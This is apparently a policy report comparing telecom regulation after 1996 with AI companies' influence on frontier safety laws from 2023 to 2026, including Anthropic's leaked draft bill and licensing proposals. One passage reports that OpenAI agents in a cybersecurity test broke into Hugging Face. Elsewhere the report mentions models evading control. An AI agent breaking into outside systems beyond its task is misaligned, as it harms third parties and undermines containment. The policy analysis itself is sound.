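| 1996 | If doing without it would raise a competitor's costs or lower its quality at all | Supreme Court rejected the test in 1999 |
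| 1999 | If doing without it would "materially" reduce a competitor's ability to offer service | D.C. Circuit rejected the test in 2002 |
| 2003 | If doing without it would probably make entry unprofitable, with the states deciding many cases | D.C. Circuit threw out much of the rules in 2004 |

In 1999 the Supreme Court objected that the FCC had required incumbents to share parts of their networks without considering whether competitors could build those parts or buy them elsewhere. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit added that newcomers in any industry face start-up costs, and that incumbents should have to share only where building a second version would be wasteful. The court also wanted the FCC to consider that companies have less reason to invest in equipment they must lease to competitors.

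The argument came to focus on the switches that route calls. Since 1999, incumbents had not been allowed to separate parts of their networks that were already connected, so a competitor could lease the line and the switch together and serve households without owning any equipment. If it used its own switch, a technician had to move each customer's wire by hand.

The FCC's 2003 rules kept switches for homes and small businesses on the list because moving the wires was expensive, but let each state remove them, for example in places with at least three competitors. The commissioners adopted the rules by three votes to two. According to the Mackinac Center's *Triennial Review Order*, the chairman, Michael Powell, accused the majority of "taking a politically expedient course instead of the right course".

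In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the D.C. Circuit ruled that Congress had given the decision to the FCC, which could not pass it on to the states. The court also found that the FCC could not justify a nationwide rule on switches without the exceptions the states were supposed to make. Light Reading's *Courts Overrule FCC Again* (2004) reported that the incumbents' share prices rose that day. In July, AT&T, which served many households through leased packages, announced that it would stop seeking new residential customers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October.

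In February 2005 the FCC ended the duty to lease switches for homes and small businesses, and gave competitors a year to move their existing customers off them. Incumbents still had to lease ordinary copper lines, but they had little duty to share new fiber running to homes. The duty to interconnect survived best. In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a state commission's power to make an incumbent provide connections to a small carrier, as JURIST's *Supreme Court rules for FCC interpretation of Telecommunications Act* (2011) reported.

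The incumbents got much of what they wanted, but this is weak evidence of regulatory capture. They won by persuading judges in open court that the FCC had misread the statute, and most FCC commissioners opposed them until the judges ruled.

### Why so many competitors failed

Competitors had about 4 percent of the country's local lines at the end of 1999, 9 percent in June 2001 and just under a fifth around 2005. Their share then fell as the leased packages disappeared. In 2001, 33 percent of competitors' business ran on their own facilities, 44 percent on leased parts and 23 percent on resold service.

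Many of the companies soon filed for bankruptcy. NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad, which sold fast internet service over leased copper lines, did so in 2001, as did Winstar and Teligent, which reached office buildings by radio. McLeodUSA and XO followed in 2002. There are three competing explanations for these bankruptcies.

Incumbents could obstruct competitors that leased their lines, because the incumbent had to process an order for every new customer. A customer who waited weeks was likely to blame the competitor. *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Network Rates* reported that in 2002 Mark Cooper of the Consumer Federation of America demanded fair access to these ordering systems and an end to "anticompetitive business practices". The best evidence of obstruction comes from New York, where many of the competitors' orders went unfilled in late 1999. Bell Atlantic paid $10 million to competitors and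 $3 million to the US Treasury. Lawsuits also left it unclear which parts of the network competitors could lease and for how long, which made it harder for them to raise money. But obstruction does not easily explain why Winstar and Teligent, which reached customers without the incumbents' wires, failed at the same time as the companies that leased lines.

In the 2002 case, Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the formula gave competitors no reason to build anything. Suppose an incumbent spends $25 a year to keep an old line working, a competitor could reach the same house by radio for $21, and the formula sets the price at $20. The competitor will lease the line, and the country will spend $4 a year more than it needs to. Breyer added that incumbents would have less reason to improve their networks if they had to share successful innovations and bear the cost of failures alone.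 He thought sharing made sense only for parts that would be wasteful to duplicate, such as a railroad bridge across the Mississippi.

The majority replied that a low lease price for the most expensive part of the network could encourage competitors to build other parts themselves. If the wires lease for $100, a competitor that can build its own switch for $7 can enter the market for $107. If the wires lease for $110, it would need $117 and might stay out. Price agreements also lasted three or four years, so a company that built something better would keep its advantage for a while. The competitors said they invested $55 billion in new facilities between 1996 and 2000, and the incumbents did not dispute the figure. Breyer answered that nobody knew how much of this money went into services the old network could not provide, or how much more a different formula would have attracted.

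Low lease prices also cannot explain the crash itself. They may have discouraged competitors from building their own networks, but they helped them stay in business. The price argument is stronger as an explanation of the incumbents' behavior. Verizon began running fiber to homes in 2004, after the FCC had exempted new fiber from most sharing. But cable companies were taking its internet customers at the time, which gave it another reason to build.

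Bad business plans and the end of easy credit best explain when the new telephone companies failed. Regulators had long kept rural rates low by charging city businesses more, so the new companies crowded into the same business districts and mostly ignored households. Many had borrowed heavily during the stock market boom and needed rapid growth to pay the interest. Some relied on the fees that telephone companies paid each other for completing calls. They signed up internet providers, which received hours of dial-up calls and made almost none, so the incumbents owed them far more than they owed in return. The FCC started reducing these fees in 2001. When investors stopped lending, companies with very different technologies failed within months of each other. Still, incumbents' delays in filling orders would have done more damage to a company with large debts than to one without them.

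The Act also failed to make the Bell companies compete with each other. They could have entered one another's territories, but they mostly merged instead. The seven companies created in 1984 had become four by the end of 2000 and three by the end of 2006, when AT&T, the former SBC, bought BellSouth. As a condition of buying Ameritech in 1999, SBC promised the FCC it would offer local service in 30 cities outside its territory, but it never became an important competitor there. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, concludes in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) that "scale won", though he wants to apply the Act's approach to AI companies.

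### Trinko and antitrust law

The unfilled orders in New York also led to an antitrust suit. Curtis Trinko's law firm bought local service from AT&T, which depended on Verizon's network. In 2000, the day after Verizon settled with the FCC, the firm sued on behalf of AT&T's local customers. According to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Trinko Decision*, the firm alleged that Verizon had discriminated against competitors to protect its local monopoly.

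In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the law firm. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the 1996 Act preserved antitrust law but did not add new antitrust duties. Under the older law, even a monopolist may usually refuse to help its rivals. The Court had once held a company liable for ending a profitable arrangement it had entered voluntarily, but Verizon had shared its network only because the Act forced it to. Scalia also reasoned that the FCC and the state were already supervising Verizon, and that judges were poorly equipped to oversee thousands of connections.

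In 1983 the Seventh Circuit held, in MCI's suit against AT&T, that a monopolist must share a facility that its rivals need and cannot duplicate. In *Trinko* the Supreme Court said it had never endorsed that doctrine, and that the doctrine was unnecessary where a regulator could order sharing. MCI might have found its case much harder to win under *Trinko*, because the FCC already regulated AT&T.

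The federal government had asked for this result. State attorneys general had argued in a brief that antitrust suits and regulation complement each other and that Congress meant to keep both (NAAG 2020). More recently, *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticized the decision's deference to a monopolist's choice of business partners.

The New York regulators acted within months of the first complaints, while the antitrust suit failed after almost four years. But Verizon paid $13 million, less than 1 percent of the $1.8 billion that MCI had won from AT&T before an appeals court ordered a new trial on damages. Without the threat of damages on that scale, a large company may treat a regulator's penalty as an ordinary expense.

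### New Zealand

New Zealand, by contrast, relied on antitrust law instead of a telephone regulator. It opened its telephone market to anyone in 1989, and in 1990 it sold the state telephone company, Telecom, to a group led by two former Bell companies, Bell Atlantic and Ameritech. Telecom kept some promises to the government about household service, such as free local calls. Competitors had to rely on the Commerce Act of 1986, which barred a dominant company from using its position to keep others out of a market, and on the government's threat to regulate if Telecom behaved badly.

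Clear Communications agreed terms with Telecom for long-distance calls and began competing in 1991. It also wanted to offer local service to businesses, but the two companies could not agree on what Clear should pay. Telecom proposed a rule developed by the economists William Baumol and Robert Willig, under which the competitor pays the cost of using the network plus the profit that the incumbent loses when a customer leaves.

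Suppose Telecom charges a business $50 a month. Using the local network costs $10, everything else costs $20, and Telecom makes $20 in profit. Under the Baumol-Willig rule, Clear pays Telecom $30 to use the network, which covers the $10 cost and the $20 profit Telecom loses. The rule's advantage is that it keeps out less efficient companies, because Clear can match Telecom's price only if it supplies everything else for $20 or less. But Telecom makes $20 from the customer whether it keeps the business or loses it. If $20 is more than a competitive market would allow, competition will not reduce it. With a price based on cost alone, Clear would pay $10 and could undercut Telecom.

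Clear sued. The High Court largely accepted the rule in 1992, but the Court of Appeal rejected it the next year. In October 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, sided with Telecom. The judges decided that a company without a dominant position would have demanded the same terms, because any seller wants to recover what it gives up by supplying a rival, and so Telecom had not used its dominance. They recognized that Telecom's price might include monopoly profits, but held that removing those was a matter for the government, which had a separate power to control prices.

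The FCC considered the same rule in 1996 and rejected it. Incumbents' retail prices had been set in monopoly markets, so a lease price that protected their existing profits would not push those prices down. The FCC could make that choice because Congress had told it to open the market. The New Zealand judges could decide only whether Telecom had broken the law, and would have had no continuing role in setting prices even if Clear had won.

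Clear and Telecom agreed on terms for local service only after the ruling, years after their talks began. A government inquiry recommended a change in 2000, and the Telecommunications Act of 2001 created a commissioner who could set interconnection terms when companies failed to agree. The commissioner would start with prices in comparable countries, and either side could then ask for a calculation based on forward-looking cost, much like the American formula.

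New Zealand's 2001 law did not require unbundling. Parliament added that duty in 2006, a year after the FCC cut it back in the United States. In 2011 Telecom split off its local lines as a separate company, Chorus, which sells access to other telecommunications companies and does not compete with them for customers.

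## How AI companies have tried to shape frontier safety law, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI companies have been arguing over what the first laws on frontier models should contain, whereas telephone companies after 1996 fought over how to apply a law Congress had already passed. Some AI companies have asked for strict rules in one place and loose ones in another.

### From licensing to transparency, 2023 to 2025

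In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, recommended to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could withdraw licenses from companies that broke its safety standards. Like Vail in 1907, Altman was inviting regulation of an industry his company led, and critics accused OpenAI of trying to shut out rivals. Altman had also told the senators that new laws should not hold back smaller companies and open-source projects, which counts against that accusation.

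OpenAI wanted less regulation in Europe. In June 2023 Time reported that the company had lobbied EU officials in 2022, while they were working on the AI Act. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, the category that carried the Act's heaviest duties. A company can consistently want licenses for powerful future models and light rules for current ones, but the European duties were already in a draft law, whereas licensing in the United States was only an idea.

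Other companies also tried to narrow the European law. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) cites attempts to widen the law's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which extra duties apply. Newcomers as well as incumbents can seek weak rules. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had co-founded the start-up Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company.

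The first major American bill on frontier safety was California's SB 1047. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans and be able to shut those models down. It would also have let the state sue over severe harm. OpenAI opposed the bill and said the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

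A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not make them liable, as SB 1047 would have. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In July 2026 Illinois added independent safety audits with a law that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills through June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones resembling industry practice had become law. Companies may have blocked the stronger bills, or legislators may have preferred requirements they knew developers could meet.

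### Preemption and campaign money

Congress has also considered preventing states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium. That December President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other agencies to identify laws that conflicted with federal policy. The order named only Colorado's law, but Axios' *AI+ Government* expected California's and New York's frontier safety laws to be the first targets. Some Republican state legislators objected because they wanted to pass their own AI laws. Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* reports that two agencies missed their deadlines in March 2026, which left states unsure which laws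 would survive.

Established companies sometimes prefer state regulators to federal ones, as AT&T did in its dispute with MCI and in the Bell Bill. But an AI developer sells the same model everywhere, so it gains from a single set of rules, especially if they are weaker than the strictest state's.

Companies have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Explaining its support, Anthropic argued that laws requiring transparency were no longer enough and that governments needed a way to slow or block dangerous models.

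In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required licensed independent auditors to check large developers every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and an office in the Commerce Department would oversee the system with $300 million over three years. The lawyer Charlie Bullock wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law.

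The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains why the timing of federal preemption matters. Nobody yet has reliable methods for testing whether a model might escape human control, or enough certified assessors to apply them. Congress can displace state law in a day, but developing those methods will take years. If Congress displaces state law first, states will lose working laws before the federal government has anything to replace them with.

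### Anthropic's draft bill

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also published a proposal in June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It compared frontier models to airplanes, which need testing and which the government can ground. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too unclear for detailed rules, so Anthropic had supported transparency laws. He now thought that Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security weaknesses, had shown that the dangers were real. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

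In October the strongest criticism came instead from AI safety advocates, who attacked a draft bill by Anthropic as too weak. Anthropic had been showing the confidential draft to congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The table compares the bill with the framework.

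| | Anthropic's June proposals | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading control |
| Who decides | The government, informed by an outside assessment and with protection against political abuse | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
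| Who tests the models | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| State laws | Displaced only where a strong federal law covers the same function | Displaced where they govern frontier AI, with exceptions such as child safety |

### When the government could block a model

The damage threshold comes from California law, which uses it to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and disclose. Under Anthropic's draft, the same numbers would limit which models the government could stop. A model likely to cause $800 million in damage and no injuries would stay on the market. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon next year might also stay on the market if a judge decided the danger was not yet imminent.

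Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the threshold did not protect companies from liability or limit the government's other powers, though he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), accepts that the threshold had always been a compromise between industry and people worried about AI. He thinks recent incidents have made a lower threshold politically possible.

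The court's role caused a sharper dispute. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's report. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft also barred other officials from suspending a model, and its wording would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

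Cimino said that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces or chemicals, but that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. He agreed that the standard of proof should not be so high that nobody could use the power. Mowshowitz answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while losing control of an AI system might be permanent, so the government should be able to remove a model first and argue in court afterward.

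Anthropic had reasons to fear abuse by the government. In March 2026 it won a preliminary court victory against the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk. The government had also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and lifted them after the company added safeguards. Mowshowitz considers these controls a crude blocking power that the government already uses without a settled procedure. Court review would make such decisions fairer, but under the draft, a model would normally stay available while the judge considered the case. Delay would therefore favor the developer, as it favored the broadcasters in the dispute over low-power FM.

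### Who would check the models

Under the draft, the developer could pay its own evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it to Commerce. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), critics compared the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July that required evaluators to hold licenses. Bullock predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A rule against tying payment to results would not prevent this, because a developer that disliked one evaluator's report could hire another the next year.

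Companies often pay for tests of their own products, and this can work, as it did for telephones under Part 68, where laboratories tested against limits published by the FCC. Anthropic's draft would never have let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so two evaluators could have tested the same model differently and both complied with the law. Because the draft would also have displaced similar state laws, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

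These gaps are hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay, which called for private evaluators to be authorized and inspected by the government and to follow set standards. Cimino said Anthropic would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

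### Which state laws would survive

The draft would have overridden the main frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, including their rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. States would have kept their laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, and people could still have sued under ordinary liability law. Hashim found most of this similar to the FRONTIER Act, apart from the limits on suspending a model.

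In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its framework, had called for "surgical" preemption. The full framework (Anthropic, 2026) said that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from state liability, and that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. Cimino repeated that position in October, saying that federal law should override state law on AI safety only if the federal standard was very strong. He compared this to nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, which Congress regulates nationally. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to vote for any bill that left states free to regulate. Mowshowitz replied that a bill with self-certified evaluators did not set a very strong standard. Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

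### Anthropic's explanations

Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's ideas into legal language and was shared with a few congressional offices that had asked what those ideas would look like as a bill. He said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz objected that a bill a company circulates shows what the company would accept, and that lawmakers would treat the bill as a starting point for negotiation.

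EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) summarizes another account, which Amodei gave on December 7. He said his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document, that he had not read the text, and that the text's preemption language was too broad. He maintained that Anthropic's position had not changed. He also described his work on a substitute for SB 1047, his conversations with governors and his support for tighter laws in several states.

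Anthropic has endorsed state laws that also bind it, which counts against the idea that it supports regulation only when it hurts rivals. Haste could explain the draft's broad preemption clause, but it explains the instructions to the court less well, because someone had to decide which harms a judge should weigh. Congressional offices also had the draft for weeks, and after it leaked, the company's spokesperson defended it as a set of sensible policies.

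### Permission to cooperate on safety

A company that slows AI development alone may lose customers to its rivals. Competitors could agree to slow down together, but many agreements to limit output are illegal under antitrust law. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let AI companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. On September 18, 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Courts generally require proof of an actual agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one because executives can reach the same view separately.

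An antitrust exemption could protect useful cooperation, such as warning a competitor about a new way around a model's safeguards, but it could also protect an agreement to delay cheaper products. The 1921 exemption for telephone mergers carried a similar risk, and the ICC apparently refused very few mergers. *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported that most of the antitrust experts the Chamber had asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could state, for example, that companies may share test results but may not agree on release dates or prices. Antitrust law would still apply if they went further.

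### Early research on industry influence

Wei and colleagues carried out one of the first systematic studies of capture in AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and foundations in the United States and Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Two members of the team independently coded the transcripts.

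| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as presenting regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Funding or shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Policymakers' respect for technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One thought that barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Another said that developers had yet to build successful businesses and so were not trying to shut out rivals, an argument that was stronger in early 2024 than it is now. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require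 what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them. Salop and Scheffman described the same strategy for product standards.

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. They also disagreed about what it should achieve, naming 14 different goals. The interview counts reflect which channels experts considered important, not how often companies succeeded, and showing everyone the same list may have prompted some answers. Even so, companies had better access to officials than anyone else did. Wei and colleagues cite one count in which industry employed 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, and another in which 77 percent of the registered meetings that senior European Commission members held on AI that year were with industry.

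Influence is easier to observe when arguments are in writing, as they are in the public comments that federal agencies invite before making rules. Some scholars fear that companies use these comments to bury officials in technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea on 2,664 comments submitted in 40 federal proceedings on AI. They left out attachments shorter than two pages and near-identical comments from mass campaigns, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

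Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization. Among comments of the same length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues therefore found little evidence that businesses use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with information. But trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited far more legal and government sources than individual businesses did. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which a study of public comments does not cover. A comment with few citations can still persuade an official who relies on the company's expertise.

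### Rules that exclude rivals

For entry-barrier capture, the main question under Carpenter and Moss's test is whether the danger justifies the burden on new firms.

Some of the evidence of danger comes from outside the companies that might profit from regulation. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident supports requiring frontier developers to test and contain their systems. It is less useful for judging which companies the rules should cover or whether a particular audit would have caught the problem.

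Audits are a fixed cost, so they take a larger share of revenue from a small developer than from a large one. David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, warned that a proposed compute threshold for safety rules could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily. His objection is sound if the threshold covers those developers, but a threshold that covers only the largest training runs avoids much of the problem. It may have to rise as computing gets cheaper.

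A rule that every model must be easy to withdraw would still favor closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI over developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it when a regulator objects, but nobody can recall every downloaded copy. The rule would also address a real hazard, because a dangerous open-weight model is hard to stop. After Amodei's December statement, some social media users asked whether Anthropic's strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors, but a commercial advantage doesn't prove that this was the company's purpose.

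The evidence so far does not establish that AI companies have shaped American AI law to keep new competitors out. Companies have asked for rules that might exclude rivals, but the main state laws require disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. None of these laws gives an incumbent a protected market like those that regulators gave local telephone companies.

### Rules that are too weak

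There is more evidence for corrosive capture. Companies lobbied to narrow the EU's AI Act, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI and other large developers opposed it. But academics and members of Congress also opposed the bill, and Newsom's objection to regulating by size was reasonable. To prove capture, a critic would need to show that the veto harmed the public and was plausibly due in large part to company pressure rather than this objection.

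Anthropic's draft is a clearer case because the company had published its own account of the public interest four months earlier. The draft was more favorable to the company than that account on evaluators, blocking and state law. Hashim attributes the change to business interests outweighing safety concerns, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had come to fear government power over itself more than weak regulation of the industry. Either motive would count as intent to serve the company. The draft still fails the test for completed capture because Congress did not adopt it and Anthropic promised changes within days. Hashim's publication, Transformer, reported that by early December none of the three main frontier bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

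A company's influence can also stall a bill before it is introduced. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report from the news service Punchbowl that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. A company that can hold up a bipartisan bill has considerable influence. Whether Anthropic wanted stronger or weaker rules would determine which kind of capture, if either, to suspect.

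## Proposals to license frontier AI models

Most of the rules that people call AI licensing would not make a developer get permission before releasing a model. Governments can control frontier models in five main ways, from the weakest to the strongest:

- Registration: a developer tells the regulator that it is training or selling a frontier model.
- Reporting: the developer publishes its safety plans and test results, and tells the regulator about serious incidents.
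- Mandatory evaluation: someone has to test the model or audit the developer, though a bad result does not by itself stop a release.
- Power to block: the developer can release the model unless the government orders it not to.
- Approval before release: the developer has to wait until the government agrees.

Even when the same officials apply the same tests, an approval requirement keeps a model from customers while the officials deliberate, whereas a power to block leaves it on sale. The court in the Hush-A-Phone case noticed a similar imbalance between AT&T and its much smaller competitor.

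### State, European and federal rules

California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on reporting. California's law covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law has similar tiers, and Illinois adds audits. Under these laws, state officials cannot stop a release. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California proposed going further in November 2026, with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs.

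The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can run its own tests, and since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it does not approve models in advance.

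Proposals in Congress grew much stronger within six months. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* called June's draft Great American AI Act a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill, because nothing in it prevented a release. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, added emergency orders that could suspend a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies. On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. The same week, three House members published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

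*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal bills but gives no numerical thresholds or exemptions for MONITOR and SAFE AI. The figures for FRONTIER come from the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which describes the July version. The November revision added a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves.

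| Law or bill | Threshold | Who is exempt from what | Who evaluates | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with $500 million or less in yearly revenue need no safety plan | The developer | The developer |
| Illinois | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Smaller developers escape the extra duties | The developer and an independent auditor | The developer |
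| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations for the heaviest duties | Open-source models without systemic risk escape some paperwork | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The developer, unless the Commission restricts the model |
| FRONTIER (July figures) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers that have spent under $1 billion on AI need no safety plan, and those under $10 billion need no permanent evaluator | Licensed private evaluators | The developer, unless the Commerce Department issues an emergency order |
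| MONITOR | Advanced models | — | Independent private evaluators | The Commerce Department, in advance |
| SAFE AI | Frontier models | — | Government evaluators inside the company | The developer, if the model meets federal standards and Commerce does not block it |

Of the three bills, only MONITOR would create a full licensing system. SAFE AI comes close, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest because the government would test models itself and could limit how fast their capabilities grow.

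An earlier Senate bill, proposed in 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would also have tied release to federal review. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold could not have released a covered model without taking part in a federal testing program and handing over code, training data and the model itself on request.

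### The case for approval before release

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Some of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the paper deserves the same scrutiny as Vail's annual reports. Its argument rests on three problems with frontier models:

- A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer neither planned nor noticed.
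- Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and users find ways around them.
- A dangerous model can spread quickly, because someone may publish it, steal it or build a similar one.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licenses. They argued that for the most capable models, acting after release could be too late. They acknowledged that such rules might reduce competition or fall under the industry's influence.

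Ordinary lawsuits are a weak substitute for licensing when the possible harm is much larger than the company's worth. A developer worth $100 million that causes $10 billion in damage can pay for at most 1 percent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Insurance would help only if an insurer could estimate the risk.

The case for approval depends heavily on how accurate the tests are. Nobody knows the relevant numbers for real models, but suppose that 10 of the next 100 models are dangerous, that releasing a dangerous one costs society $2 billion on average, and that wrongly blocking a safe one costs $500 million. A test that catches half of the dangerous models and wrongly fails a tenth of the safe ones prevents $10 billion in harm and causes $4.5 billion in losses. If it catches only one dangerous model in ten, it prevents $2 billion in harm and still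 causes $4.5 billion in losses. Even that weaker test could be worthwhile if some of the harm it prevented would be catastrophic or irreversible, which is what advocates of licensing fear most.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, argued that transparency without binding standards would keep falling short. They asked for standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. Both arguments have merit. Regulators could learn from developers' reports which tests predict real failures, but a developer that reports a serious danger may still be free to release the model.

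### The break-in at Hugging Face

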